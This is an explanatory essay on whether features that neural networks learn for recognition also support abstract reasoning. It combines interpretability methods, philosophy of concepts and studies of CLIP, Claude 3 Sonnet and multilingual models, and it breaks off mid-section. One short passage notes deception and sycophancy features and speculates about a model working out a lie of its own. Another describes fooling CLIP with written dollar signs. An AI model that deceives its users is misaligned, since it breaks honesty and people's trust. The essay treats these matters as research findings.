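# Whether features learned for recognition support abstract reasoning in neural networks

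## Features, recognition and reasoning in a neural network

A neural network that learns to recognise objects or continue text develops features, which are internal signals whose strength tracks a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog in a photograph or the language of a sentence. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these networks, have found and labelled many features. It is less clear whether a network can also reason with its features by combining them, passing them to new operations, or using them when the property they track is absent from the input.

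A language model is a network that predicts the next word of a text. If it is given a Spanish passage that never names the language, it has to detect that the passage is in Spanish to continue it correctly. The passage could also be followed by the question "What currency did this language's home country use before the euro?" The answer, the peseta, also depends on the passage being in Spanish, but writing Spanish doesn't require knowing about pesetas. The model might use the same internal feature for both tasks, or a different one for each.

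In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported an experiment of this kind in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers gave the model short prose passages whose language was evident but unstated. They set it four kinds of task that all depend on the passage's language: continue the passage, say whether it switches language partway through, name the language, and answer a related question, such as one about the old currency or a famous author who wrote in that language.

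### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it using weights that were set in training and are the same for every input, and passes on a new list. The numbers in these lists, called activations, vary with the input. A list of activations is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

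Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. It starts as an embedding, a vector that stands for the token itself, and every layer reads from it and adds its own output to it. At any depth the stream is therefore a plain sum:

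residual stream after layer L = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer L

Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's, and the MLP layers between them process each position separately. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the stream's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model's prediction comes from those scores. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

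Elhage and colleagues point out that, because layers only add to the stream, whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer actively removes it. Once a layer writes a signal for Spanish, every later layer can read it, including any that deal with currencies. Whether they do depends on their weights.

### Features as directions

In most of this research, a feature is a direction or a single unit in a network's activations whose strength tracks some property. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives each feature its own direction W, so when several features are active with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. A neuron in the next layer can then pick out one feature in a single step by measuring how far the vector points in that feature's direction. The best-known example is from word embeddings, where the vector for "king",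 minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen".

That famous illustration is less reliable than it seems. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, scored 75% on one set of analogies but under 30% on a larger benchmark. It also lists features that no single direction captures, such as the days of the week, which some transformers arrange in a circle. Researchers can also miss a feature by looking for the wrong property. In a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, simple classifiers could tell white stones from black ones only 62–75% of the time, but their accuracy reached 99% when they were trained to tell "my" stones from "your" stones.

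Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, usefully distinguish a "feature", which is a numerical value inside the network, from a "concept", which is a quality that people can put into words. Matching features to concepts is a separate task, and it can go wrong.

A network can also hold more features than it has dimensions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with n. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call storing extra features this way superposition, and demonstrated it by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity (each feature was absent 80% of the time), it stored four features as two pairs pointing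 in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like faint activity in others, an effect called interference. Sparse features rarely occur together, so the benefit of superposition often outweighs the interference. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far their toy results extend to real networks. Still, superposition would explain why a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, and why researchers need special tools to find features.

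### Methods for reading and changing activations

Probes and sparse autoencoders read activations. Patching, steering and ablation change them.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations, such as whether a passage is in Spanish. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers inserted into the hidden layers, because a probe that scores well shows that the information is present at that depth but not how the network uses it. Researchers also need to check that the information is present at all, since a probe can score well by memorising individual words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check, a control task in which researchers give words random labels to find out how much of a probe's success is unrelated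 to the concept.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In one common version training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x is the original activation vector, x̂ the reconstruction and z the list of feature strengths. The first term penalises inaccurate copies and the second penalises the use of many features at once. An SAE needs no list of properties in advance, so it can turn up features that nobody thought to look for, but finding a feature in this way is no evidence that later layers read it.

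Patching replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another to see how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If a researcher copies one activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run and the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. *reward-lens* (2026) explains that copying from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether a component is sufficient for the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that both tests are most informative when the two prompts differ in a controlled way.

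Steering strengthens or weakens a feature by adding a vector to the activations: h′ = h + αd, where h is the activation, d is the feature's direction and α is the strength. It shows that a direction can change the output only if a random vector of the same size does not have the same effect. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, ran this comparison on Qwen 3.5-2B, a small open model. With steering along a "language" direction at one layer, 99.4% of the characters in the model's replies to English prompts were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random vectors of the same size. Steering from English to Spanish also worked. These tests measured the language in which the model wrote, so they do not show whether the model would use the same direction to answer a question about currency.

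In ablation, researchers remove a feature or component and measure what the network can no longer do. To ablate a single direction d, they subtract the activation's component along d. When Srivastav did this with Chinese prompts, removal in the early and middle layers left the share of Chinese characters in the output at 89%, while removal at the last layer cut it to 17.6% and the model drifted into English. Such a drop suggests that the network needs the feature at that point, but it can also mean that the edit damaged the network more generally by producing activations unlike those it normally processes.

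### Recognition use and reasoning use

A network uses a feature for recognition when the feature helps it classify, parse or continue the input that activated the feature. It uses a feature for reasoning when the feature serves as input to an operation determined by the task, such as an inference, a comparison or a recombination.

Continuing the Spanish passage is a recognition use of the feature, because the feature arises from the text and helps to extend that same text. Answering the currency question is a reasoning use. The steps from language to country to former currency come from the question, and they would work equally well for French (the franc) or Italian (the lira). Naming the language is a borderline case, because it classifies the passage but only happens because someone asked.

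"Recognition" and "reasoning" describe how a network uses a feature, so a single feature may serve both or only one. This distinction is narrower than the philosophical question of what it takes to have a concept.

Next-word prediction falls partly under recognition. That may seem odd, given that the next word is not yet there to be recognised, but much of the work lies in identifying what sort of text has come before. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) treats prediction in this way: the text so far gives partial information about hidden properties, and those properties determine what follows. In simplified form,

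P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(next word | z) × P(z | text so far)

where z stands for a possible hidden state, such as "Spanish, past tense, news report", and the sum runs over all such states. Estimating the last factor is recognition in the ordinary sense. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that, under mild assumptions, a trained model's internal vectors approximate a linear transformation of these probabilities. If so, features for language or tense are what one should expect from training on next words alone. A model can be sensitive to such a property without having to name it.

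Other predictions take a further step. One of Anthropic's test prompts reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To complete it by inference, a model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs, though "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. As with the Spanish passage, the model receives text and predicts the next word, so the format doesn't show whether a prediction involves recognition or reasoning.

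A correct answer is weak evidence of how a model reached it. Suppose a model answers "peseta" to a question about a Spanish passage. It may have used a feature for Spanish to get from the language to Spain, and then to Spain's old currency. It may instead have gone straight from a few words in the passage, such as a Madrid street name, to a currency that often appears near them in its training text. Or it may encode Spanish twice, with one version controlling grammar and vocabulary and the other used to answer questions. Test accuracy is the same in all three cases. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the model could represent the language well but have learned nothing about currencies. To separate these possibilities, researchers have to change the candidate feature and see which answers change.

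### What a feature's label leaves out

The distinction matters for interpretability because of how researchers label features. An SAE can produce far more features than people can inspect by hand, so researchers automate the labeling. In the basic procedure that Peng and colleagues describe, a language model receives texts on which a feature is strong and texts on which it is weak, and describes what the strong ones have in common. To check the label, a model marks which further texts contain the concept, and researchers compare its marks with the feature's actual strength. Both steps test only which inputs activate the feature, so a label such as "Spanish text" describes what the feature detects but not what the network does after detecting Spanish.

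The inputs that activate a feature don't always indicate its effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) shows a feature that responds mainly to sentences about business and financial competition but promotes the concept of war in the output, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a feature that makes a model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs.

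Labels based on outputs fill part of the gap by describing what a feature promotes when someone increases its activation. They don't show whether a feature that promotes Spanish words also contributes to an answer about pesetas.

Much of the practical interest is in features with more worrying names. Lee and colleagues list deception, sycophancy and security vulnerabilities among the features that researchers have reported in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. If a deception feature activates while a model reads a crime novel, the model has probably recognised a lie in the plot. The feature would have the same label if the model were using it to work out a lie of its own.

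## What separates a concept from a detector

When philosophers of mind discuss people and animals, they distinguish a detector, which goes into a certain state when a certain thing is present, from a concept, which is a component of thoughts. A smoke alarm detects smoke but can't think about it. Someone with the concept of a dog can think that dogs bark, that the neighbour's dog is ill, or that there are no dogs on the Moon.

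Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the default position in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations, or structures in the mind that form parts of thoughts. A rival view treats concepts as abilities, so that having the concept CAT might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and draw some inferences about them. On either view, a concept must differ from a detector, and two proposals about how they differ are especially useful for neural networks.

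### Recombination and freedom from the stimulus

The philosopher Gareth Evans set out the generality constraint in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Evans held that thinking that John is happy draws on two abilities, one for thinking about John and one for thinking of something as happy. Someone who can think that John is happy and that Harry is sad must therefore be able to think that John is sad and that Harry is happy. In general, a thinker who can think that a is F must be able to think that a is G, for every property G they can conceive of. Evans limited this to combinations that make sense, which excludes thoughts such as "Julius Caesar is a prime number".

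A system with a separate ability for each of 50 names and 50 properties can combine these 100 abilities into 2,500 thoughts. A system that stored 2,500 separate responses could behave the same way, but if both had to learn a new name, the first would gain 50 thoughts at once, while the second would have to learn each of them.

In *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), the American philosopher Elisabeth Camp argues that, besides recombining representations, a thinker must be able to entertain many of the resulting thoughts when not directly confronted with the situations they are about. Without this ability, called stimulus independence, an animal could have a rich and orderly set of representations and still only react to what is in front of it. Camp's "many" is also a weaker demand than Evans's "every".

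Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug play devices*, points out that most research on concepts concerns categorisation, because experimenters need participants to respond to a stimulus. He thinks it is just as important that people can use concepts to work out what to do, or what is the case, without a current stimulus.

### A thermostat, a bee and a dog classifier

In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the heating. The strip's shape tracks temperature very well, but it fails Evans's test because the thermostat has nothing to combine it with. The thermostat can't represent that the kitchen is cold but the bedroom is not, or that yesterday was colder. The shape also fails Camp's test, since the strip bends only when the temperature changes.

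Honeybees are a harder case. A bee that has found food dances on the vertical comb of its hive. The angle of the dance indicates the food's direction relative to the sun, and the length of each run indicates its distance. Any direction can go with any distance, so the bees that follow a dance can fly to places they have never visited. This is real recombination, but over a very small range of contents. As far as anyone knows, no dance can indicate that the food is not to the north, or that it was closer yesterday.

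The bees that follow the dance also act on information about food they can't see or smell. This looks like stimulus independence, although the dance is itself a stimulus that prompts their flight. Whether such behavior is enough for a concept depends on how strictly one reads the two tests. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has argued that it is, and that insects can have simple concepts if each concept combines with some others.

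The third system is an image classifier that labels photographs of dogs. It passes a photograph through many layers and ends with a vector of activations h. It then computes a score for the label:

dog score = w · h + b

where w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The classifier may do the same for a thousand other labels, and it may be more accurate than most people at telling breeds apart. But the score goes nowhere except into the choice of label. The classifier can give high scores to both "dog" and "ball" for one photograph, but has no way to represent that the dog is chasing the ball, or that there would be no dog if someone had shut the gate.

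Vervet monkeys similarly give different alarm calls for different predators, and each call leads to a suitable escape. In a comment on Shea's work, Camp describes this as a system in which each type of predator has its own representation, which leads to its own type of action. She grants that the system is systematic, but only thinly, because each representation is an independent unit. The labels of a dog classifier are independent in the same sense.

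The classifier also does badly on stimulus independence, because its activations depend entirely on the photograph. A researcher could switch on the dog feature while the classifier processes a picture of an empty field, but the independence would then come from the researcher.

Stimulus independence is harder to define for a language model. Every activation in a transformer depends on the text it has received, including text it has written, so strictly speaking nothing in it is independent of the input. A more useful requirement is that the model can use its representation of dogs when the text neither mentions nor describes one, for instance because dogs are relevant to a problem it is working on. Human thoughts have causes too, and Camp's criterion rules out only representations that need the thing itself to be present.

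*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why researchers who study networks can overlook this requirement. The review describes a permissive notion of representation, common in machine learning, on which any internal state that carries information about something represents it. It notes that researchers usually apply this notion to things in an agent's immediate surroundings. The notion is harder to apply to imagination, because it is unclear what sensory data an imagined scene would be a function of.

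### Fodor's pet fish

Some philosophers hold that having certain concepts, such as RED or WATER, is partly a matter of being able to recognize their instances. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued against this view in "There Are No Recognitional Concepts; Not Even RED" (1998). If he is right, even a perfect dog detector is not part of the concept DOG.

Fodor starts from the fact that people can think an enormous number of thoughts, and that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary, for example, can think that Mary loves John. The standard explanation is compositionality, meaning that people build complex thoughts from simpler concepts by general rules. Fodor infers that whatever is essential to a concept must also compose. If recognising red things were essential to RED, and recognising apples to APPLE, those two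 abilities should together yield the ability to recognise red apples.

Having a concept may well require being able to recognise its instances in the case of apples, but Fodor argues that it doesn't in general. Nobody can recognise every dog under all conditions, because some dogs are too far away and others might look exactly like cats. So having DOG could require at most the ability to recognise good examples in favourable conditions. But what counts as a good example of a combined concept doesn't follow from what counts as a good example of each part. A dog or a cat is a good example of a pet, and a trout might be a good example of a fish. A goldfish is a poor example of both but an excellent example of a pet fish.

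Suppose a network's pet detector gives a goldfish a score of 0.4 and its fish detector gives it 0.5. If an eel in a restaurant tank gets the same two scores, any rule that uses only those scores, whether it multiplies them, averages them or takes the smaller, will give the eel and the goldfish the same result.

The favourable conditions for recognising a combination of properties can't be derived from those for recognising each property. Fodor's *Having Concepts* (2004) illustrates this with an invented "night-flying bluebird". It is easiest to see that something is blue in daylight and that it flies at night at night, but the best way to identify the bird might be a song that has nothing to do with either property.

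In *The Fodorian Fallacy* (2002), the French philosopher François Recanati accepts that recognition doesn't compose but denies that this makes it inessential to concepts. He argues that Fodor confuses two kinds of inheritance. If having the concept WATER requires the ability to recognise water, then so does having WATER TANK, because WATER TANK contains WATER. Recanati calls this simple inheritance. Compositional inheritance would mean that having WATER TANK also requires the ability to recognise water tanks, which does not follow. Only simple inheritance is needed to explain why nobody can have RED APPLE without having RED.

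Fodor sometimes replied that this merely stipulates that the requirement carries over, whereas his own principle explains it. Recanati answers in *The Fodorian Fallacy* that no stipulation is needed, since the complex concept has the simple one as a part. He seems right on this narrow point. Having a bicycle means having wheels, even though a bicycle is not a kind of wheel. *The notion of a recognitional concept and other confusions* (2010) replies instead that philosophers should drop the notion of a recognitional concept, and that Fodor's attacks would fail even if the notion were worth defending.

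The part of the argument that Fodor and Recanati both accept matters most for neural networks. A network with a pet detector and a fish detector does not automatically have a pet-fish detector. Training could produce one, but the network would need another for every other combination. By contrast, someone who knows that pets need feeding and fish need water can conclude that a pet fish needs both, even if they would fail to recognise one. A network could draw this conclusion with the same two features it uses for detection, but only if its other computations can use them as representations of pets and fish.

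Fodor has a further objection that applies to the dog classifier. If dogs barked and nothing else did, someone who had the concept BARKER but not DOG could sort dogs from everything else without a mistake. To find out which concept they were using, we would have to ask how they would sort a dog that doesn't bark or a barking animal that isn't a dog. A classifier that has learned to detect leads and collars raises the same question, which researchers can answer with photographs of stray dogs.

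Test cases cannot always show which concept a sorter is using. Every closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, so a sorter that counts sides and one that counts angles will sort every possible figure the same way. Fodor concludes that sorting shows possession of a concept only if one already knows that the sorter is using that concept, which makes the test circular.

His own proposal is that having the concept DOG is simply being able to think about dogs as such. Thinking about Granny's favourite animals doesn't count, even if they happen to be dogs. This avoids the circle, but it is of little use to an experimenter because it does not specify what would show that a network was thinking about dogs as such.

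### Does a network have to redescribe what it knows?

In *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), the philosopher Andy Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith drew on child development to argue that knowledge can be in a system without being available to the rest of that system. A child or a network may first learn to do something well with knowledge that is built into the procedure for doing it and unavailable elsewhere. To use that knowledge for other things, the system has to re-encode it in a form that other processes can use. They called this re-encoding representational redescription.

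Karmiloff-Smith's 1990 study of children's drawings illustrates the idea. She asked children to draw a house or a person, and then one that doesn't exist. Children of about five could draw an ordinary house fluently, but when they tried to invent one, they mostly changed the size or shape of its parts or left some out. Children of about nine also moved parts to new places and added parts from other things, such as wings on a house. The younger children knew how to draw a house but could not yet break that knowledge into parts they could recombine.

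Redescription belongs to a larger dispute about how minds develop. Karmiloff-Smith's *Précis of Beyond modularity*, which summarises her 1992 book, seeks a middle position between Fodor's view that much of the mind's structure is innate and Jean Piaget's view that children construct it. She argues that Fodor divides the mind too rigidly into specialised modules, which handle tasks such as vision, and a central system that does the thinking. Redescription would let knowledge pass gradually from the modules to the central system.

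Neural networks of the time seemed to stop at the first stage. NETtalk, a network from the 1980s, learned to pronounce written English. When researchers grouped its internal activations by similarity, the vowels fell into one group and the consonants into another. But NETtalk could use this distinction only for pronunciation. It could not count the vowels in a word or explain what a vowel is. The researchers had done the redescription themselves by analysing the network from outside.

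Clark and Karmiloff-Smith held that people keep reorganising their knowledge after they have mastered a task. Ordinary network training does not do this by itself, because it changes the weights to reduce errors, and once few errors remain, little drives further change. This argument is strong for a network with one task but weaker for a modern language model, whose training text includes pronunciation guides, grammar lessons and rhymes. Training on such varied text may reward the model for making one piece of knowledge available to many tasks, but whether it has had that effect is an empirical question.

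The philosopher Cameron Buckner gives a more favourable account of what recognition alone can achieve. In "Empiricism Without Magic" (2018) he argues that deep convolutional networks, the kind then standard for classifying images, perform a real form of abstraction. He connects this to an old problem for empiricists, who hold that knowledge comes from experience but had never explained well how the mind gets from examples to a general idea. John Locke thought that people form a general idea of a triangle from seeing particular ones. George Berkeley objected that nobody can picture a triangle without picturing a particular kind, such as an equilateral one.

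Buckner finds a possible mechanism in the way these networks alternate between two kinds of operation. A convolution slides a small filter over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position, so that it can find, say, a vertical edge wherever it occurs. The network then sets negative values to zero and often pools neighbouring results by keeping only the largest:

pooled value = max(a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄)

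where a₁ to a₄ are the filter's outputs at four neighbouring positions. If the edge moves from one of these positions to another, the pooled value stays the same. Each round therefore removes a little irrelevant variation while it combines simple patterns into more complex ones. After many rounds, photographs of the same kind of object, taken from different angles and in different light, can produce similar activations. Buckner calls this process transformational abstraction. On this account a general representation of triangles needn't look like any triangle. It can be a region in the network's activation space into which triangles of all shapes fall.

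This weakens one part of Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's case, since each layer of a convolutional network already re-encodes what the previous layer found. But whether anything other than the classifier uses the result remains open. Baker and colleagues distinguish information in a usable format from information that a system actually uses. The retina's output, in their example, contains information about which object a person is looking at, but the format is unusable because the brain must process it further before a simple decoder could extract the object's identity. Buckner explains how a network can perform that processing, but Clark and Karmiloff-Smith also require that the rest of the system can use the outcome.

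### Two kinds of computation

Several computations could use the same feature and still be only a collection of reflexes. Shea develops a helpful distinction in "Moving Beyond Content-Specific Computation in Artificial Neural Networks". A content-specific computation works only because of what its particular representations are about. For example, a strong connection from a network's dog feature to its barking feature gives good results because dogs bark, but it would give bad results if it ran from the fish feature instead.

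A computation that is not content-specific works for any content of the right form. The textbook example is the inference "all Fs are G, and a is F, so a is G", which is valid for dogs and barking and also for an invented animal that someone has just described. To use it, a system must be able to apply the same operation to new contents.

A model might answer the question about the peseta using a separate learned link from each language to its old currency, or using one operation that takes any country and finds its former currency. Only the operation could also handle a made-up country whose currency the prompt had just introduced.

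Shea thinks human reasoning is only partly general. Shea describes each concept in a thought as giving access to a large body of information. Some of it consists of stored beliefs, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Much of it comes from simulation, as when someone imagines whether a sofa will fit through a door, which draws on specialised, content-specific systems for vision and movement. Concepts allow general reasoning to use these systems. Finding content-specific links in a network therefore does not show that it can't reason, though finding only such links would be stronger evidence.

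### The argument in three premises

Together these ideas suggest an argument that a feature supports abstract reasoning about something, C:

1. The feature tracks C across varied inputs.
2. Computations beyond recognition read that feature.
3. Those computations can combine it with other contents at will.

Therefore, the feature supports abstract reasoning about C.

"At will" means that the network can make whatever combination a task requires, including combinations that never appeared in training.

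Fodor would object to premise 1. If barking and being a dog always go together in the data, a feature that tracks one tracks the other, so tracking alone can't establish that the feature is about dogs. He also wouldn't regard tracking as necessary for thought, since people can think about things they could never recognise. Buckner gives the best defence of premise 1 for image networks. He would probably deny that a feature is abstract only if premises 2 and 3 also hold, because he regards tolerance of irrelevant variation as itself a form of abstraction. That part of the disagreement is largely about what "abstract" means.

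Clark and Karmiloff-Smith would reject premise 2 for any network that has only learned to perform a single task. Fodor objects to it on different grounds. If every inference were essential to having a concept, he argues, no two people would share any concept, because everyone has some eccentric beliefs about nearly everything. If only some were essential, there would have to be a principled way to pick them out, and he thinks nobody has found one. This is a serious problem for a theory of what concepts are, but it is less serious for the argument here, which concerns what a network can do with a feature and does not require any particular inference.

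Premise 3 is the most contested. Fodor would deny it for most networks, for reasons he and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave in 1988. Evans's constraint requires nearly all combinations, while Camp would accept many and Carruthers some. Shea's distinction adds the condition that combining contents must not depend on a separate learned link for each pair. Someone who holds that concepts are abilities could leave out premise 3 and say that a network already has CAT if it can sort cats and draw a few inferences about them.

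People, too, satisfy premise 3 only within limits. They lose track of long sentences and fail to connect facts they know well, so a fair test can't demand perfection from a network. Researchers also can't test every combination, because the number grows too quickly, so they have to rely on a sample. The most informative combinations in it are those the training data is least likely to contain.

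## How abstract recognition features are

The first premise requires a feature to track a concept across varied inputs, and the more varied the inputs, the harder this is to satisfy. A dog detector that works only on photographs taken from the side may be tracking a certain outline. An outline can't explain the behaviour of a detector that also responds to cartoon dogs, dogs seen from above and the written word "dog".

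Researchers call features or representations "abstract" in at least three senses:

- **Invariance across surface forms.** A feature responds to the same thing in different guises, such as a photograph, a drawing and a name, or one sentence in several languages.
- **Instances and discussion.** A feature responds to a thing and also to text about that kind of thing, such as faulty code and an essay on software bugs.
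- **Transferable layout.** The network arranges its activations so that a readout learned in one condition works in another. For example, a colour readout trained on squares also works on circles.

A network can be abstract in one of these senses but not the others. For example, its layout can transfer even if no single unit tracks the variable.

### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

In 2005 neuroscientists reported a cell in the human brain that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name, but not to other names. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports similar units in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. One of them responds to photographs of spiders, to an image of the word "spider" and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. By contrast, the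 paper shows that a person detector in Inception v1, an older image classifier, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them.

The spider neuron's concept is less clear, since a spider and Spider-Man are different things that share a name and a theme. OpenAI's summary of the work, *multimodal neurons*, describes CLIP's highest layers as organising images into "a loose semantic collection of ideas". Some of the groupings are harmful. One neuron links the Middle East with terrorism, and another responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

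Invariance also made CLIP easy to fool. Its finance neuron responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", so the researchers could make the model classify a picture of a dog as a piggy bank by writing dollar signs on it. Even handwritten text in a photograph often worked. Because the neuron doesn't distinguish a thing from a written sign for it, it helps to recognise a theme but causes errors when the task is to say what is in the picture.

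OpenAI's researchers also looked for a San Francisco neuron but didn't find one, although CLIP could often identify photographs taken in the city and sometimes the neighbourhood. They suspected that the model encoded this information as a direction or in some more complicated form.

### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Sparse autoencoders can find such directions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of them, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet.

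One feature in the largest SAE responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In each of their examples, this feature had a higher average activation than any other. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, even though the SAE's training data contained only text.

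The best test of what a feature tracks involved a feature for errors in code. It was active when the variable "right" was misspelled as "rihgt" in a Python function. It was also active for the same mistake in C and Scheme, two very different languages, so it was not specific to Python. It was inactive when someone asking for walking directions wrote "turn rihgt", so it was not a general detector of spelling mistakes. It was active for division by zero, so it was not limited to misspellings in code. Each comparison ruled out a label that fit the earlier examples.

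Another feature in the same study responds to functions that add numbers. In one example, it was active on the function name "bar" when earlier lines defined "bar" as adding its inputs, and inactive when they defined it as multiplying them. It was also active when "bar" called another function that did the adding. The name "bar" doesn't indicate addition, so a detector of surface forms could not do this. When the researchers forced the feature on while the model processed a program that multiplied 1 by 2, the model output 3, their sum.

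Templeton and colleagues describe other features that respond both to code with security vulnerabilities and to abstract discussion of such vulnerabilities. A simpler explanation is that these features track the topic of computer security, which the code and the discussion share. Reasoning about security also requires distinguishing "this program is unsafe" from "this article is about unsafe programs". A feature that is equally active in both cases can't make that distinction, so the model would need other features for it.

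The study has several limits that bear on premise 1:

- Strong activations fit the labels well, but weak ones fit less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds weakly to other bridges and to other sights in San Francisco. The researchers measured this on four features that they had chosen for being easy to interpret.
- They had difficulty measuring sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature responds when its concept is present. A feature could be right whenever it is active and still miss many cases.
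- Features for basic code syntax carried over from Python to related languages such as Java, but not to more distant ones such as Haskell. The code-error feature was the only one they had found that clearly spanned many programming languages.
- Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them.

The number of features found for a concept also depends on the size of the SAE. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE corresponds to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest, each more specific. It is therefore risky to infer from an SAE that a model has exactly one representation of a concept.

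### Sharing across languages

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tested whether invariance across languages comes from models internally translating everything into English, the dominant language in their training data. GPT-2, a small, older language model, still formed a shared multilingual space when trained on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, so the space does not depend on English. Sawant and Krejčí place this space in the middle layers, where an entropy measure of how widely features are shared among languages rises sharply.

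Many features are nonetheless specific to one language. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the same sentences in ten languages, which kept the meaning roughly constant. Some features responded far more to one language than to the others. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found many such features, mostly in the middle to late layers, and used them to identify a text's language about as accurately as fastText, a standard tool.

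The two sets of findings are compatible, since a model that answers in Spanish has to represent both the content of its answer and the language. A feature for Spanish is also invariant, because it responds to Spanish text on any topic, so calling a feature abstract is informative only if one says what it ignores.

Relations seem harder to find in a network than concepts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on giving the opposites of words in several languages. It found neurons for the language and for the concept, but no single neuron for "opposite" that was active on every prompt. On a different task, about the capitals of US states, it found an important neuron that was active on every prompt. The model may spread "opposite" over many neurons, so not finding a single neuron is weak evidence that it lacks a general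 representation of the relation.

A network may use the same components for different languages but pass different signals through them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) found that prompts in different languages used similar components in Gemma 2 2B, but the prompts clustered by language when grouped by the signals passing through those components.

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) suggests that models share circuitry across languages most readily where the languages require the same operation. It examined subject–verb agreement, as in "she walks" but "they walk", in 29 languages and five model families. The circuits for languages that mark agreement on the verb were more like each other than like the circuits for languages that don't.

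### A colour readout that works on new shapes

The tests so far measure which inputs activate a feature, while cross-condition generalisation measures how the activations are arranged. Researchers train a linear readout to distinguish two values of a variable on inputs from one condition, then test it on inputs from another. If it still works, the network represents the variable in the same way in both conditions.

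Suppose a network sees squares and circles that are either red or blue. The table gives its activations in two possible layouts, one with two units and one with four.

| Input | Rectangular layout (a₁, a₂) | Separate-units layout (a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Blue square | (1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Red circle | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Blue circle | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

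In the rectangular layout, a readout trained on the two squares can learn

score = a₁ − 0.5

and answer "blue" when the score is positive. The red circle then scores −0.5 and the blue circle +0.5, so the readout is right about circles without having seen one.

In the separate-units layout, each unit responds to one combination of colour and shape. A readout trained on the squares can learn

score = a₂ − a₁

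which gives −1 for the red square and +1 for the blue one. It learns nothing about a₃ and a₄, because both are zero for every square. Both circles score 0, and the readout has to guess.

Colour is still fully decodable in the separate-units layout, because a readout trained on all four inputs can learn a₂ + a₄ − a₁ − a₃. An ordinary probe trained on a mixture of shapes would therefore score 100% in both layouts, so its accuracy would not distinguish them.

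The two layouts differ in the arrows that lead from red to blue. In the rectangular layout, the arrow is (1, 0) for both squares and circles, so the two arrows are parallel and the cosine of the angle between them is 1. In the separate-units layout, the arrows are (−1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1, 1), which are at right angles and have a cosine of 0.

One advantage of separate units is that a linear readout can pick out any set of inputs, including "red square or blue circle", which no linear readout can pick out in the rectangular layout. But, as with the pet-fish detector, the network needs a new unit for every combination.

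### Training on several tasks

A network might develop the rectangular layout if it has to perform several tasks on the same inputs. Johnston and Fusi tested this in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (2023), using simulated stimuli, each described by five continuous variables.

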